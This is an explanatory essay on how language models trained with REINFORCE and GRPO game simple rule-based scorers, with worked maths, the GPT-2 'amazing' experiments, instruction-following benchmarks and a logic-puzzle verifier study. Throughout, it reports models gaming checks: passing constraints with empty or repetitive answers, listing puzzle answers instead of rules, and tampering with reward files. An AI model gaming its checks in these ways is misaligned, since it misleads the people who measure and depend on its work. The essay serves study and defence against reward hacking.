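# How language models fine-tuned with REINFORCE game simple rule-based scorers, and why divergence penalties do not always stop them

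## The model, the rule that scores it, and REINFORCE

Reinforcement learning is a common way to fine-tune a language model, which means adjusting an already trained model toward a particular behaviour. The model writes texts, a scorer rates them, and the training procedure changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring texts become more likely. The ratings can come from people, from a second model that imitates people's judgements, or from a short program that checks a fixed rule. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook, calls training with such programs reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and dates the name to autumn 2024. These programs take little compute and always give the same text the same score, but text that nobody would want to read can easily satisfy them.

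In a simple example of the problem, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, writes 25 tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A program gives the text a reward of 1 if it contains the word "amazing" and 0 otherwise. The set-up comes from Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), who trained the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on nine such single-word rules in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They reported that about 1 text in 1,000 contained "amazing" before any training. An appendix to the same paper reports 4,600 hits in a million samples, nearly five times that rate, so the figure is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

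Here are three texts, made up for illustration, that all earn the full reward:

- "The view from the top of the ridge was amazing, and we stayed until the very last of the evening light had gone."
- "The committee will meet again on Thursday to discuss the budget for the new school roof, and members of the public may attend amazing"
- "It was an amazing amazing amazing amazing amazing amazing", and so on to the last token.

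The program returns 1 for all of these sentences. The ridge sentence is presumably the kind the rule's author had in mind, while the committee sentence has the word tacked on at the end, where it adds nothing.

The rule is only slightly simpler than some used in practice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open language model, includes a stage of reinforcement learning on 14,000 prompts. Each prompt has two to six constraints that a Python program can check, such as keyword requirements and length limits.

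### Policy, scorer and divergence

The policy, π, is the language model being trained. It is a probability distribution over outputs, where π(x) is the probability that the model generates the text x. This equals the product of the probabilities the model gives to each token in turn. If there is a prompt, these probabilities are conditional on it, but the GPT-2 example has no prompt. The reference model, π₀, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so π and π₀ are identical when training starts.

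The scorer is the program that reads an output x and returns its reward r(x). The constraint is the condition the scorer checks, here that the output contains "amazing". The pass rate is the share of the policy's outputs that satisfy the constraint. Because the rewards are 0 and 1, the pass rate equals the average reward, which starts at about 0.001 here.

Whole texts have tiny probabilities, so their logarithms are easier to work with. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat. A difference of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability, and a factor of 1,000 is about 6.9 nats.

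Training moves the policy away from the reference model, and the usual measure of how far is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The sum runs over all possible texts. It equals the average, over texts drawn from the policy, of the text's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, measured in nats. As an example, we can group all texts into two outcomes, those with "amazing" and those without, and suppose that training has raised the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.5.

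| Outcome | Reference π₀ | Policy π | ln(π/π₀) | π · ln(π/π₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.21 | 3.11 |
| Does not | 0.999 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.35 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 2.76 |

So the divergence is 2.76 nats at a pass rate of 0.5, and it would be ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, at a pass rate of 1. The order of the two distributions matters, because the divergence of the reference from the policy is only 0.69 nats at a pass rate of 0.5.

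These two-outcome figures are lower bounds on the divergence over individual texts. They equal it only if the policy keeps the reference model's proportions within each group, so that one "amazing" text remains as common relative to another as it was before training. Otherwise the divergence is larger, and can be much larger. For example, if a policy always writes the same 25-token sentence, and the reference model gives each token in it a probability of about 1 in 20, each token adds about 3 nats. The divergence is then about 75 nats, even if the pass rate is perfect.

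### REINFORCE and its relatives

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is about the simplest procedure that raises the pass rate. Wolfe, in *REINFORCE*, an introductory essay on its use with language models, treats the entire output as one action that earns one reward. That suits the word rule, since only a finished text can be said to lack the word. Each update has three steps:

1. Sample a text x from the policy.
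2. Run the scorer to get r(x).
3. Move the parameters by α · r(x) · ∇ log π(x).

Here ∇ log π(x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of x fastest, and α is a small step size.

The pass rate is Σ π(x) r(x), and its gradient is Σ r(x) ∇π(x). Because ∇π(x) = π(x) ∇ log π(x), the gradient is the average of r(x) ∇ log π(x) over texts drawn from the policy, which step 3 estimates from samples. This requires no derivative of r, so the scorer can be any program, including one that searches for a string.

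At the start, nearly every sample gets reward 0 and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If 1 in 1,000 samples passes, a batch of 256 texts, the size that Khalifa and colleagues list for REINFORCE, has only about a 23% chance of containing a pass. When a text passes, the update raises the log-probability of the whole text. If that text is the committee sentence, the update makes the school roof more likely along with "amazing". Only further samples separate the two, because texts that mention the roof without "amazing" still get reward 0.

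Updates from so few samples are noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a number b, called a baseline, from the reward, so that the weight on a text becomes r(x) − b. A well-chosen b reduces the scatter of the updates around their average. It does not change the average itself, because the extra term is proportional to Σ π(x) ∇ log π(x). This sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it equals 0. Wolfe uses the average reward as the baseline, either over the current batch or over training so far. If that average is 0.5, a passing text has weight +0.5 and a failing one −0.5, so failures move the parameters too. Once every text in the batch passes, a batch-average baseline makes all the weights 0 and learning stops, whatever the texts look like.

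Later methods differ mainly in what they subtract and in how far they let the policy move at once:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward at each token. It uses the prediction as the baseline, and it clips updates that would change the policy too much in one go.
- REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the critic. It samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each with the average reward of the others.
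- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clipping.

In a group of eight outputs where two pass, RLOO gives each passing output a weight of 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failing one a weight of 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. Under GRPO, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the weights are 1.73 and −0.58.

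The instruction-following experiments of 2025 and 2026 use GRPO. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) and *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) apply it to models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, about 15 to 270 times the size of the small GPT-2. As in REINFORCE, two outputs for the same prompt with the same reward start with the same weight, so the committee sentence counts for as much as the ridge sentence. Many recipes also subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, which can give the two sentences different weights.

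### What counts as degenerate satisfaction

Degenerate satisfaction means passing the scorer with an output that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. In the GPT-2 example, suppose the purpose is to produce readable English in which "amazing" adds to the meaning. The ridge sentence then satisfies both the rule and its purpose, while the committee sentence and the string of repetitions satisfy only the rule.

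Research on instruction following makes the same distinction. For Goldstein and colleagues, a model follows instructions when it satisfies the explicit constraints while still performing the task. Yoon and colleagues measure the two parts separately. A program checks the constraint, and three language models acting as judges rate from 1 to 10 how well the response answers the request. In their most striking example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model released in 2026, was given a request alone and wrote an explanation that the judges rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers in the response, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave this full credit, and the judges rated it 2.00. The model could handle the request, so inability does not explain the second answer. Training against such checkers might explain it, but one example from a finished model cannot settle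 that.

Reward hacking is the better-known term. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, defines it in the usual way, as an agent obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. The term covers any way to get a higher measured reward that bypasses or damages the intended result. Degenerate satisfaction is narrower because it is a property of a single output, and a person who knows the purpose can judge it by reading that output.

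An output that lacks the required word, such as "The view from the ridge was wonderful," correctly earns 0. If a policy produces only such outputs, its failure to learn the task is visible in the pass rate. Degenerate satisfaction can't be detected this way because it produces a high pass rate.

An agent that can run code might also tamper with the scoring program, for example by overwriting the file that holds its reward or reading the expected answers. *Multi-step SWE* lists this separately from passing checks without doing the work, and defends against the two differently. It runs the agent's code as an unprivileged user that cannot write the reward file, and it makes the checks harder to pass without doing the work. One check tests a program that computes the layout of web pages. A program could print the same value every time and be right about that value for most page elements, so the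 check gives credit for an element only if all of its layout values are correct. GPT-2, with 25 tokens and no tools, cannot tamper with its scorer, and file permissions would not stop it from writing "amazing amazing amazing".

Mode collapse is the concentration of the policy's probability on a few outputs. It is a fault in the distribution, and each individual text can still be good. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, ran a variant of REINFORCE whose reward was a sentiment classifier's verdict multiplied by the text's probability under GPT-2. In a set of 10,000 samples, every one was the sentence "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" It is good English and the classifier accepts it, so a single sample would not reveal the problem. They remark elsewhere that a 100% pass rate is trivial to reach by repeating one sentence. Mode collapse can also occur together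 with poor text, as in their run on the word "Vampire", where plain REINFORCE ended up producing a few strings that mostly repeated that word.

How much the definition leans on purpose is easiest to see in a borderline case. Here is another made-up text:

> Rain on the allotment.
> One bean, overnight,
> has climbed the whole pole.
> Amazing.

As in the committee sentence, the required word comes last and has no grammatical connection to the words before it, but the poem would be worse without it. If the rule is meant to produce readable English in which the word contributes something, the poem is a real pass. If it is meant to collect dictionary examples of "amazing" in front of a noun, the poem is useless and the pass is degenerate. If it is meant only to plant a search keyword, even the committee sentence is good enough. The text and the rule are the same in each case, so a program given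 only those two can't tell whether the pass is degenerate, and whoever writes the rule has to state its purpose.

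## Writing the scoring rule: what it leaves unchecked

The scorer for "amazing" doesn't measure anything else its author wants from the text, because readability and meaning are hard to program. Longer and more elaborate rules have the same gap. A simple way to find the gap before training is to look for the output that takes the least effort and still passes.

### Public sets of rules

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check, including keywords, word counts, bullet points, JSON format and a ban on commas. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each with one to three of these instructions. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 77% of the prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many leading models scored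 above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters, and concludes that most models had overfitted to the 25 kinds of instruction. It introduces a second benchmark, IFBench, with 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of instruction. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% on it.

They also wrote 29 rules for training, called IFTrain. To make a training prompt, they take a request from an existing dataset and append one or more rules from IFTrain or IFEval. The reward is a weighted sum of the checks the response passes. They call this method IF-RLVR, short for instruction following with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

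Checkers sometimes misjudge whether a response follows the rule. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the last sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text break the string match. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score, which also checks versions of the response with the asterisks, first line or last line removed, and counts a pass if any version passes. But this score can wrongly pass a response that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line may bring it under the limit.

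Better programming can reduce such errors, but it wouldn't help with the committee sentence, which does contain "amazing". Goldstein and colleagues criticise the common benchmarks on this ground, arguing that the checks are independent of the task the response is meant to perform.

### The least that passes

The table gives some common rules, the least effortful output that satisfies each, and what the author probably wanted.

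| Rule | Least effort that passes | What the author wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "amazing" | The word alone, or at the end of any text | A text in which the word adds to the meaning |
| Contains a word from a list of praise | "good", in every text | Praise in varied and fitting words |
| Answers "yes", "no" or "unclear" | "yes", every time | The right option |
| Contains exactly five numbers | "0 1 2 3 4" | An answer that makes use of five numbers |
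| Is valid JSON | An empty pair of braces | A record with its fields filled in |
| Has at least 900 words | One phrase, over and over | A detailed answer |
| Has at most 50 words | One word | A concise answer |
| Is Python code that compiles | An empty file | A program that does the job |

Real outputs come close to these. In one example from Yoon and colleagues, the prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. A policy trained with IF-RLVR answered "!?!? preludes !?!? caprichos !?!? romances !?!? ballads". The response used the right separators and listed all four items but defined none of them. It passed, with a quality rating of 1 out of 10. Another prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function that used no word more than five times. The trained policy answered only "config", which also passed and was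 also rated 1. Before training, the policy had satisfied the same rule with a proper explanation rated 7, so the rule did not prevent a good answer.

A model can most easily satisfy upper limits and bans by writing very little, and minimums by repeating itself. Combining the two doesn't help much, since 90 copies of one word satisfy a rule that requires between 80 and 100 words. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example with four rules, attached to a word problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most. The response must have at least 972 words, use "interview" five times, include four other keywords and highlight six passages. The output they print is just the keywords in bold, repeated line after line. This serves all four rules but never gives the answer to the problem (a cut of 19.60 yuan per pot, for a daily profit of 10,404 yuan).

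A scorer for code can run tests as well as check that the code compiles. But *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker that runs only visible tests can reward code that doesn't implement the intended function. If the only test of a sorting function is the list 3, 1, 2, then a function that always returns 1, 2, 3 will pass. The paper proposes "fuzzing" the checker before training, which means feeding it many generated outputs and looking for bad ones that it accepts. For the word rule, this takes a minute, because the committee sentence is enough to show the flaw.

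Some scoring rules leave nothing unchecked. One IFTrain rule requires the model to repeat the request word for word without answering it. A program can check this fully by comparing the output with the request, so the easiest output that passes is the one the rule's author wanted.

### The gap in terms of Bayes' rule

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what such a reward omits. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. The probability of y as a response to the request and constraint together is

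p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

Here p(c | y, x) is the probability that y satisfies the constraint, which is 1 or 0 if a program can check this. The term p(y | x) is the probability of y given the request alone, a proxy for whether y answers the request. The denominator, p(c | x), is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

The checker stands in for p(c | y, x), but the reward has no term for p(y | x), the probability of the response given the request. All passing responses therefore get the same score, whereas Bayes' rule would rank them by that probability.

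In the GPT-2 example there is no request, so p(y | x) is π₀(y), the probability of the text under the reference model. Suppose GPT-2 gives "amazing" a probability of 1 in 200 after "The view from the top of the ridge was", and 1 in 100,000 after "members of the public may attend". The scorer gives both sentences a 1, so if the rest of the two texts is equally probable, the ridge sentence is 500 times as probable as the committee sentence by Bayes' rule.

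The probability p(y | x) falls with every token, so short texts tend to be more probable. Suppose a bare list of numbers has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −5 nats, for a total of −50, and a good explanation has 300 tokens with an average of −1, for a total of −300. The list is then more probable. A model that samples its responses will still nearly always write an explanation, because there are so many possible explanations, but a search for the single most probable response could return the list.

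Yoon and colleagues avoid this by averaging the log-probability over tokens. In one of their examples, the request is to explain relativistic speed and the constraint is to put an emoji after every sentence. The response from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, averaged −1.25 nats per token given the request alone and had a quality rating of 5. After IF-RLVR, the model's two-sentence response averaged −5.05 nats and had a rating of 2. The probability of a typical token thus fell from about 29% to about 0.6%. The average is still only a rough guide to quality, since repetitive text can score very well on it.

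### Frontier models with and without a constraint

Yoon and colleagues also tested how much this matters for the strongest current models by giving each one the IFBench requests with and without the appended constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers. Every tested model did well on the requests alone and got lower ratings when the constraints were included. The ratings fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

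DeepSeek V4 Pro's response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," comes from this test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, judges instruction following only by the IFBench pass rate, so that response would count as a success in its ranking.

Some of the fall in quality comes from constraints that make a good answer harder to write, rather than from shortcuts. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and no summary like that will be very good. The judges also rate only how well the response answers the request, not whether it follows the constraint. IFBench has a rule against any whitespace, and a judge may well mark down a response with no spaces even though the user asked for it. But Pyatkin and colleagues checked the prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint.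 The five-number rule leaves room for an explanation, so DeepSeek's answer is a clear case of a shortcut.

The test therefore shows a fault in the measure, which gives full credit to a response that answers nothing. It does not by itself show what training did to these models, because they also differ in size, data and much else. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts of where such behaviour comes from, one in which the model already had it before reinforcement learning and another in which reinforcement learning amplifies it. The frontier results fit both. Comparing the same model before and after training is more informative, and Yoon and colleagues find lower quality after training in such comparisons.

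### Reward hacking and its definition

The word rule is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its author wants, and it works well on ordinary text. Suppose that 95% of the GPT-2 texts that contain "amazing" use it sensibly. In a million samples, about 1,000 pass and only 50 of those are bad, so the correlation between passing and serving the author's purpose is about 0.97. But this figure describes the texts that GPT-2 writes before training. Training on the score changes which texts the policy writes, and the bad passes can go from 50 in a million samples to nearly all of them without any change in the rule. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the average reward can rise while performance on the intended task falls, as the model produces accepted errors more often.

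Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the average reward of a policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its average under the true reward, which measures what the author wants. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

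So moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Leaving something out of the reward doesn't always make it hackable. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner.

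For the word rule, let the true reward be 1 if the text is readable English in which "amazing" adds to the meaning, and 0 otherwise. If each policy always writes one fixed text, the rule is unhackable. A hack would require a text that has a true reward of 1 but fails the check, and every text with a true reward of 1 contains "amazing" and so passes.

The result changes when a policy samples its texts, as language models do. Suppose a policy writes the ridge sentence half the time and "The view from the ridge was wonderful" the other half. Its pass rate is 0.5, and half of its texts serve the purpose. A policy that always writes the committee sentence has a pass rate of 1, but none of its texts serve the purpose. The committee policy therefore scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, which makes the pair hackable. If the author cares only about readability, the pair is hackable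 even for policies that always write the same text, because the "wonderful" sentence is better English than the committee sentence but scores 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general result. Over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The word rule fails this condition because it ties the ridge and committee sentences. The theorem also holds for smaller sets of policies if they contain an open set, which is roughly a policy together with all small variations on it. The theorem may not apply directly to a particular language model, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10¹¹⁷ possible 25-token texts, and 117 million parameters cannot vary all their probabilities independently. This limitation hardly matters for the word rule, because the model only has to be able to approximate the two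 policies in the example.

They also prove that every finite set of policies that differ in their behaviour has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Whether the word rule is such a proxy depends on which policies are in the set. If the set contains only the original GPT-2 and a policy that always writes the ridge sentence, the rule ranks them correctly. Adding the committee policy makes the rule hackable, because moving from the original GPT-2 to the committee policy raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 1 but lowers the share of texts that serve the purpose from 0.00095 to 0.

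Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. Their definition covers only whether a bad move exists, not whether training is likely to make it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition from Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what happens in training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. This definition gives no single answer for the word rule, because many policies have a pass rate of 1. One that always repeats "amazing" does worse than the original GPT-2, while one that always writes the ridge sentence does far better. The rule scores both equally, so the outcome depends on which policy training reaches.

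### A shortcut in logic puzzles

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a similar shortcut in a task unrelated to wording. Their puzzles describe a set of trains, with details such as the colour of each car, and give each train's direction. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", and write it as a short logic program. The checker runs the program and compares its output with the correct directions. A program that just lists the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound", passes without containing any rule.

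They detect this by running the same output on a copy of the puzzle that renames the trains and cars. A rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list that mentions train0 doesn't. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed copy.

On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano used the shortcut 368 times and GPT-5 used it 4 times. GPT-5 mini didn't use it at low reasoning effort, but used it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Most shortcuts came on the harder puzzles. Some outputs had the form of a general rule, but their conditions just listed individual cars. The models that had not been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o and three Ministral models, never used the shortcut.

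This comparison alone is weak evidence about training. OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, so Helff and colleagues had to assume how they were trained. Two open models that had this kind of training, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, never used the shortcut either. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, used it 13 times.

Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. With the original checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off while the score on the original puzzles kept rising, until the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model size and one kind of puzzle, but since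 only the checker differed, it is good evidence that the weak checker caused the shortcut.

Renaming works because a real rule about trains doesn't depend on their names, and a program can test that. A similar test for "amazing" is harder to find. Deleting the word and checking whether the text still works would separate the ridge sentence, which breaks, from the committee sentence, which doesn't. But it would wrongly reject the allotment poem, which is still grammatical without its last line even though the word was worth having there.

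## Training on the score alone: how degenerate outputs win

Every policy that always includes "amazing" has a pass rate of 1, whether its texts resemble the ridge sentence or the committee sentence. Khalifa and colleagues draw these policies as a surface in the space of all distributions and point out that plain REINFORCE may land anywhere on it. Once the policy reaches the surface, further training on the same score does not push it toward a better point. Its final texts therefore depend on where it started and on the updates that brought it there.

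### If every text had its own parameter

The updates are easiest to follow in an imaginary policy that has one adjustable number, θ_i, for each possible text i. A softmax turns these numbers, called logits, into probabilities:

π_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_k exp(θ_k)

Let r_i be the reward of text i and J the pass rate. REINFORCE samples a text x and moves the parameters by α · r(x) · ∇ log π(x). For this policy, the derivative of log π(x) with respect to θ_i is 1 − π_i if x is text i, and −π_i if it is any other text. The average of r(x) times this derivative has two parts. Text i comes up with probability π_i and adds π_i r_i, while the term −π_i applies to every sample and adds −π_i J. The expected update is therefore

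Δθ_i = α · π_i (r_i − J)

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline does not change this. A passing text moves up by α π_i (1 − J), and a failing text moves down by α π_i J.

Now take two passing texts, i and j. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is θ_i − θ_j, and it changes by

α (π_i − π_j)(1 − J)

If text i is the more common of the two, this is positive, so its lead grows with every step. The growth slows as J approaches 1 and then stops, but the lead never shrinks.

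The effect can be extreme. Suppose that there are about 100,000 possible texts, and that the policy starts with a pass rate of 0.001 made up as follows:

- 95 passing texts have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each.
- One passing text has a probability of 5 in 100,000.
- 99,900 failing texts have a probability of 1 in 100,000 each.

The most common passing text starts with 5% of the passes. If we follow the expected update in small steps, the difference between exp(−θ_j) and exp(−θ_i) stays constant for any two passing texts. Here that difference is 100,000 − 20,000 = 80,000, so exp(θ) for each of the 95 rarer texts can't exceed 1/80,000, or 1.25 times its starting value. The most common text has no such limit, and by the time the pass rate reaches 0.5, it accounts for 99.9% of the passes.

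Together, the 95 texts were 19 times as common as the winner at the start, but this didn't help them because the update for each text depends only on its own probability. One stock phrase can therefore beat many good sentences that are each rare. Even if all the passing texts start out equally common, some will be sampled before others during training, and those gain a lead that then grows.

This explains mode collapse but not nonsense. The passing text that was most probable before training comes to dominate, and it may be good English. Under the probabilities assumed earlier, the ridge sentence is 500 times as probable as the committee sentence, so it would dominate.

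The imaginary policy also could not learn the word rule in practice. There are about 10¹¹⁷ possible texts of 25 tokens, so training would almost never sample the same one twice, and raising the logit of one text would leave the other logits unchanged. A real model learns because what it picks up from one text carries over to others, which is also why it comes to put "amazing" where it doesn't belong.

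### Raising the word everywhere

A language model chooses one token at a time, so the next step is to look at the logit of "amazing" after a particular opening c, such as "members of the public may attend". Let V(c) be the chance that a text with this opening will pass once it is finished. If the model had a separate logit for each token after each opening, the expected update to the logit of "amazing" would be

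α · P(c) · π(amazing | c) · (1 − V(c))

where P(c) is the probability that the policy writes the opening at all. The last factor is 1 − V(c) because writing "amazing" makes a pass certain.

This expression is never negative, so the expected update never lowers the word's logit, however badly the word fits after an opening. Every text that contains the word earns the full reward, so no failing text can count against it. If the opening already includes "amazing", V(c) is 1 and the update is zero, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages a second use.

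GPT-2 stores one vector per token and computes the token's logit at each position by comparing that vector with the model's internal state there. A change to the vector for "amazing" therefore alters its logit at every position in every text, including positions after the word has already appeared. If each opening had separate logits, the word would at least rise fastest where it was already likely.

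Raising the logit of "amazing" at every position is a very effective way to raise the pass rate. Suppose a text has 25 independent and identical positions, and "amazing" has a probability of 0.00004 at each. The pass rate is then 1 − (1 − 0.00004)²⁵, or about 0.1%. At this point, a parameter that raises the word's logit at all 25 positions has a gradient 25 times as large as one that raises it at a single position. A parameter that acts only after phrases like "The view from the top of the ridge was" has a far smaller gradient, because few texts contain such a phrase.

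The table shows what happens if training finds only this one change and keeps making it. The last two columns give the resulting divergence from the reference model and the smallest divergence possible at the same pass rate.

| Pass rate | Rise in the word's logit | Probability at each position | Average uses per text | Divergence (nats) | Least possible (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.56 | 0.027 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
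| 95% | 8.07 | 0.113 | 2.8 | 19.8 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 8.53 | 0.168 | 4.2 | 31.3 | 6.8 |
| 99.9% | 8.98 | 0.241 | 6.0 | 47.3 | 6.9 |

At a pass rate of 95%, about 79% of the texts contain "amazing" at least twice, although the rule asks for it only once. The word repeats because the policy makes it likely enough at each position that few texts omit it altogether. Most of the damage occurs between pass rates of 95% and 99.9%, where the number of uses and the divergence both more than double for a gain of about five percentage points.

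Positions in real text are neither independent nor alike. If the probability of "amazing" is 1 in 200 after "The view from the top of the ridge was" and 1 in 100,000 after "members of the public may attend", raising its logit by 8.07 increases these probabilities to 94% and about 3%. The first result looks like success, but an ordinary text has many more places like the second, and each now has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of a misplaced "amazing".

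If we still assume that the positions are independent and alike, the policy with the least divergence at a pass rate of 100% writes "amazing" about once per text, with the first use equally likely at any position. To do this, it must give the word a probability of 1/25 at the first position and, until the word appears, 1/24 at the next, then 1/23, and so on up to 1 at the last. Once the word appears, its probability must drop back to 0.00004. The model would have to keep track of how much room is left and whether it has used the word, and in real text it would also have to steer towards sentences where the word fits. This is much more to learn than a higher logit, and it increases the reward only slightly.

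An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests that it is hard for a small model to learn to include a required word every time. They took the 4,600 texts containing "amazing" from their million GPT-2 samples, set 500 aside, and fine-tuned GPT-2 to imitate the rest, using ordinary supervised training with no reward. The version that best predicted the 500 held-out texts included the word in only 56% of its own texts. Further training raised that share but worsened the fit to the held-out texts, which means the model was memorising its examples. They take this as a hint that it is difficult to impose such a rule strictly without moving far from the original model, though a shortage of data may explain part of the result, since there were only about 4,100 training texts. Here the worsening fit to the held-out texts at least showed that training had gone too far, whereas training on the score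 alone provides no such signal.

The distortion also depends on how rare the word is before training. If the pass rate were already 50%, raising the logit by about 1.5 would be enough to reach 95%, and this would take about 2 nats instead of 20. A model that often satisfies a rule before training needs the shortcut much less.

### Seventeen rules on GPT-2

Khalifa and colleagues tested this most directly by training the small GPT-2 separately on each of 17 rules. Nine rules each required a particular word. Before training, GPT-2's rate of using these words ranged from 7 texts in 1,000 for "US" to 6 in 100,000 for "amusing". Four rules required at least one word from a list about kitchens, fantasy, politics or computers. The other four used a classifier to judge whether the text was very positive, positive, very negative or clickbait. Texts for the word-list and classifier rules were 40 tokens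 long.

REINFORCE learned the rule even for the rarest words, which gave it very little to learn from. With batches of 256 texts, a policy that uses "amusing" at GPT-2's original rate produces a passing text only about once in 65 batches.

During training they measured the pass rate, the divergence from GPT-2 and two kinds of variety: how many different words a text contains, and how much the texts overlap with one another. Averaged over the 17 rules, plain REINFORCE reached its maximum pass rate very early. By then the policy was very far from GPT-2, its texts repeated the same words, and they closely resembled one another. (How early this was in absolute terms is unclear, because the main text of the paper puts the length of training at 30,000 steps and the list of settings puts it at 3,000.)

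The best-known example of a degenerate output is "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance", which comes from the run with the "very positive" classifier, so no rule required any of those words. The appendix also prints randomly selected texts from the single-word runs. The table gives the opening of one REINFORCE text for each of the seven rarer words, and its last column describes texts from another version of REINFORCE that was run for comparison.

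| Required word | GPT-2 texts with the word | Plain REINFORCE | Reward multiplied by the text's probability under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 in 1,000 | "Canada is with China. Canada is not oil." | The list of countries from a web form, 10,000 times in 10,000 |
| amazing | 1 in 1,000 | "The vegan and amazing! It's amazing! We've been incredible!" | A request to tip "John" for his designs, one version of it 1,940 times |
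| restaurant | 6 in 10,000 | "The first American restaurant chain restaurant chain restaurant chain" | A questionnaire about opening and credit cards, 10,000 times |
| Paris | 5 in 10,000 | "A Paris Paris Paris Paris" | A news item on the Paris climate accord, one version of it 3,770 times |
| Vampire | 9 in 100,000 | "When the Vampire Vampire Vampire" | A rule from a trading card, 10,000 times |
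| Wikileaks | 8 in 100,000 | "The leak of Wikileaks from leaked by Wikileaks" | Unrelated texts without the word |
| amusing | 6 in 100,000 | "This amusing, amusing, amusing" | Unrelated texts without the word |

All the printed REINFORCE texts for these seven words pass, and nearly all are useless. They repeat the required word again and again. A higher logit at every position would explain some repetition, but it predicts only a few uses scattered at random. The "amazing" run settled on strings of short, grammatical exclamations such as "It's amazing!" This makes sense if the policy has also learned which tokens lead to the word. "Amazing" is likely to follow "It's", so the updates raise the probability of "It's" too.

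Some of the repeated words earned no reward. The "Canada" texts also repeat "oil", and the "amusing" texts often switch to a string of "hilarious" or "absurd". Two things could account for this. REINFORCE credits every token in a passing text, so "oil" becomes more likely whenever it appears near "Canada". GPT-2 also tends to store similar vectors for words with similar meanings, so a change that makes "amusing" more likely can do the same for "hilarious". The samples can't show how much each contributed.

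The runs also differed in how often they repeated the exact same text. In the "Vampire" run, one string appeared 1,576 times in 10,000 samples and another 1,370 times. In the "amusing" run, the most common printed text appeared 51 times. In the "amazing" run, the printed texts are all variations on the same exclamation, but each appeared only once, so a count of exact duplicates would miss the problem.

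### Rewarding probability as well

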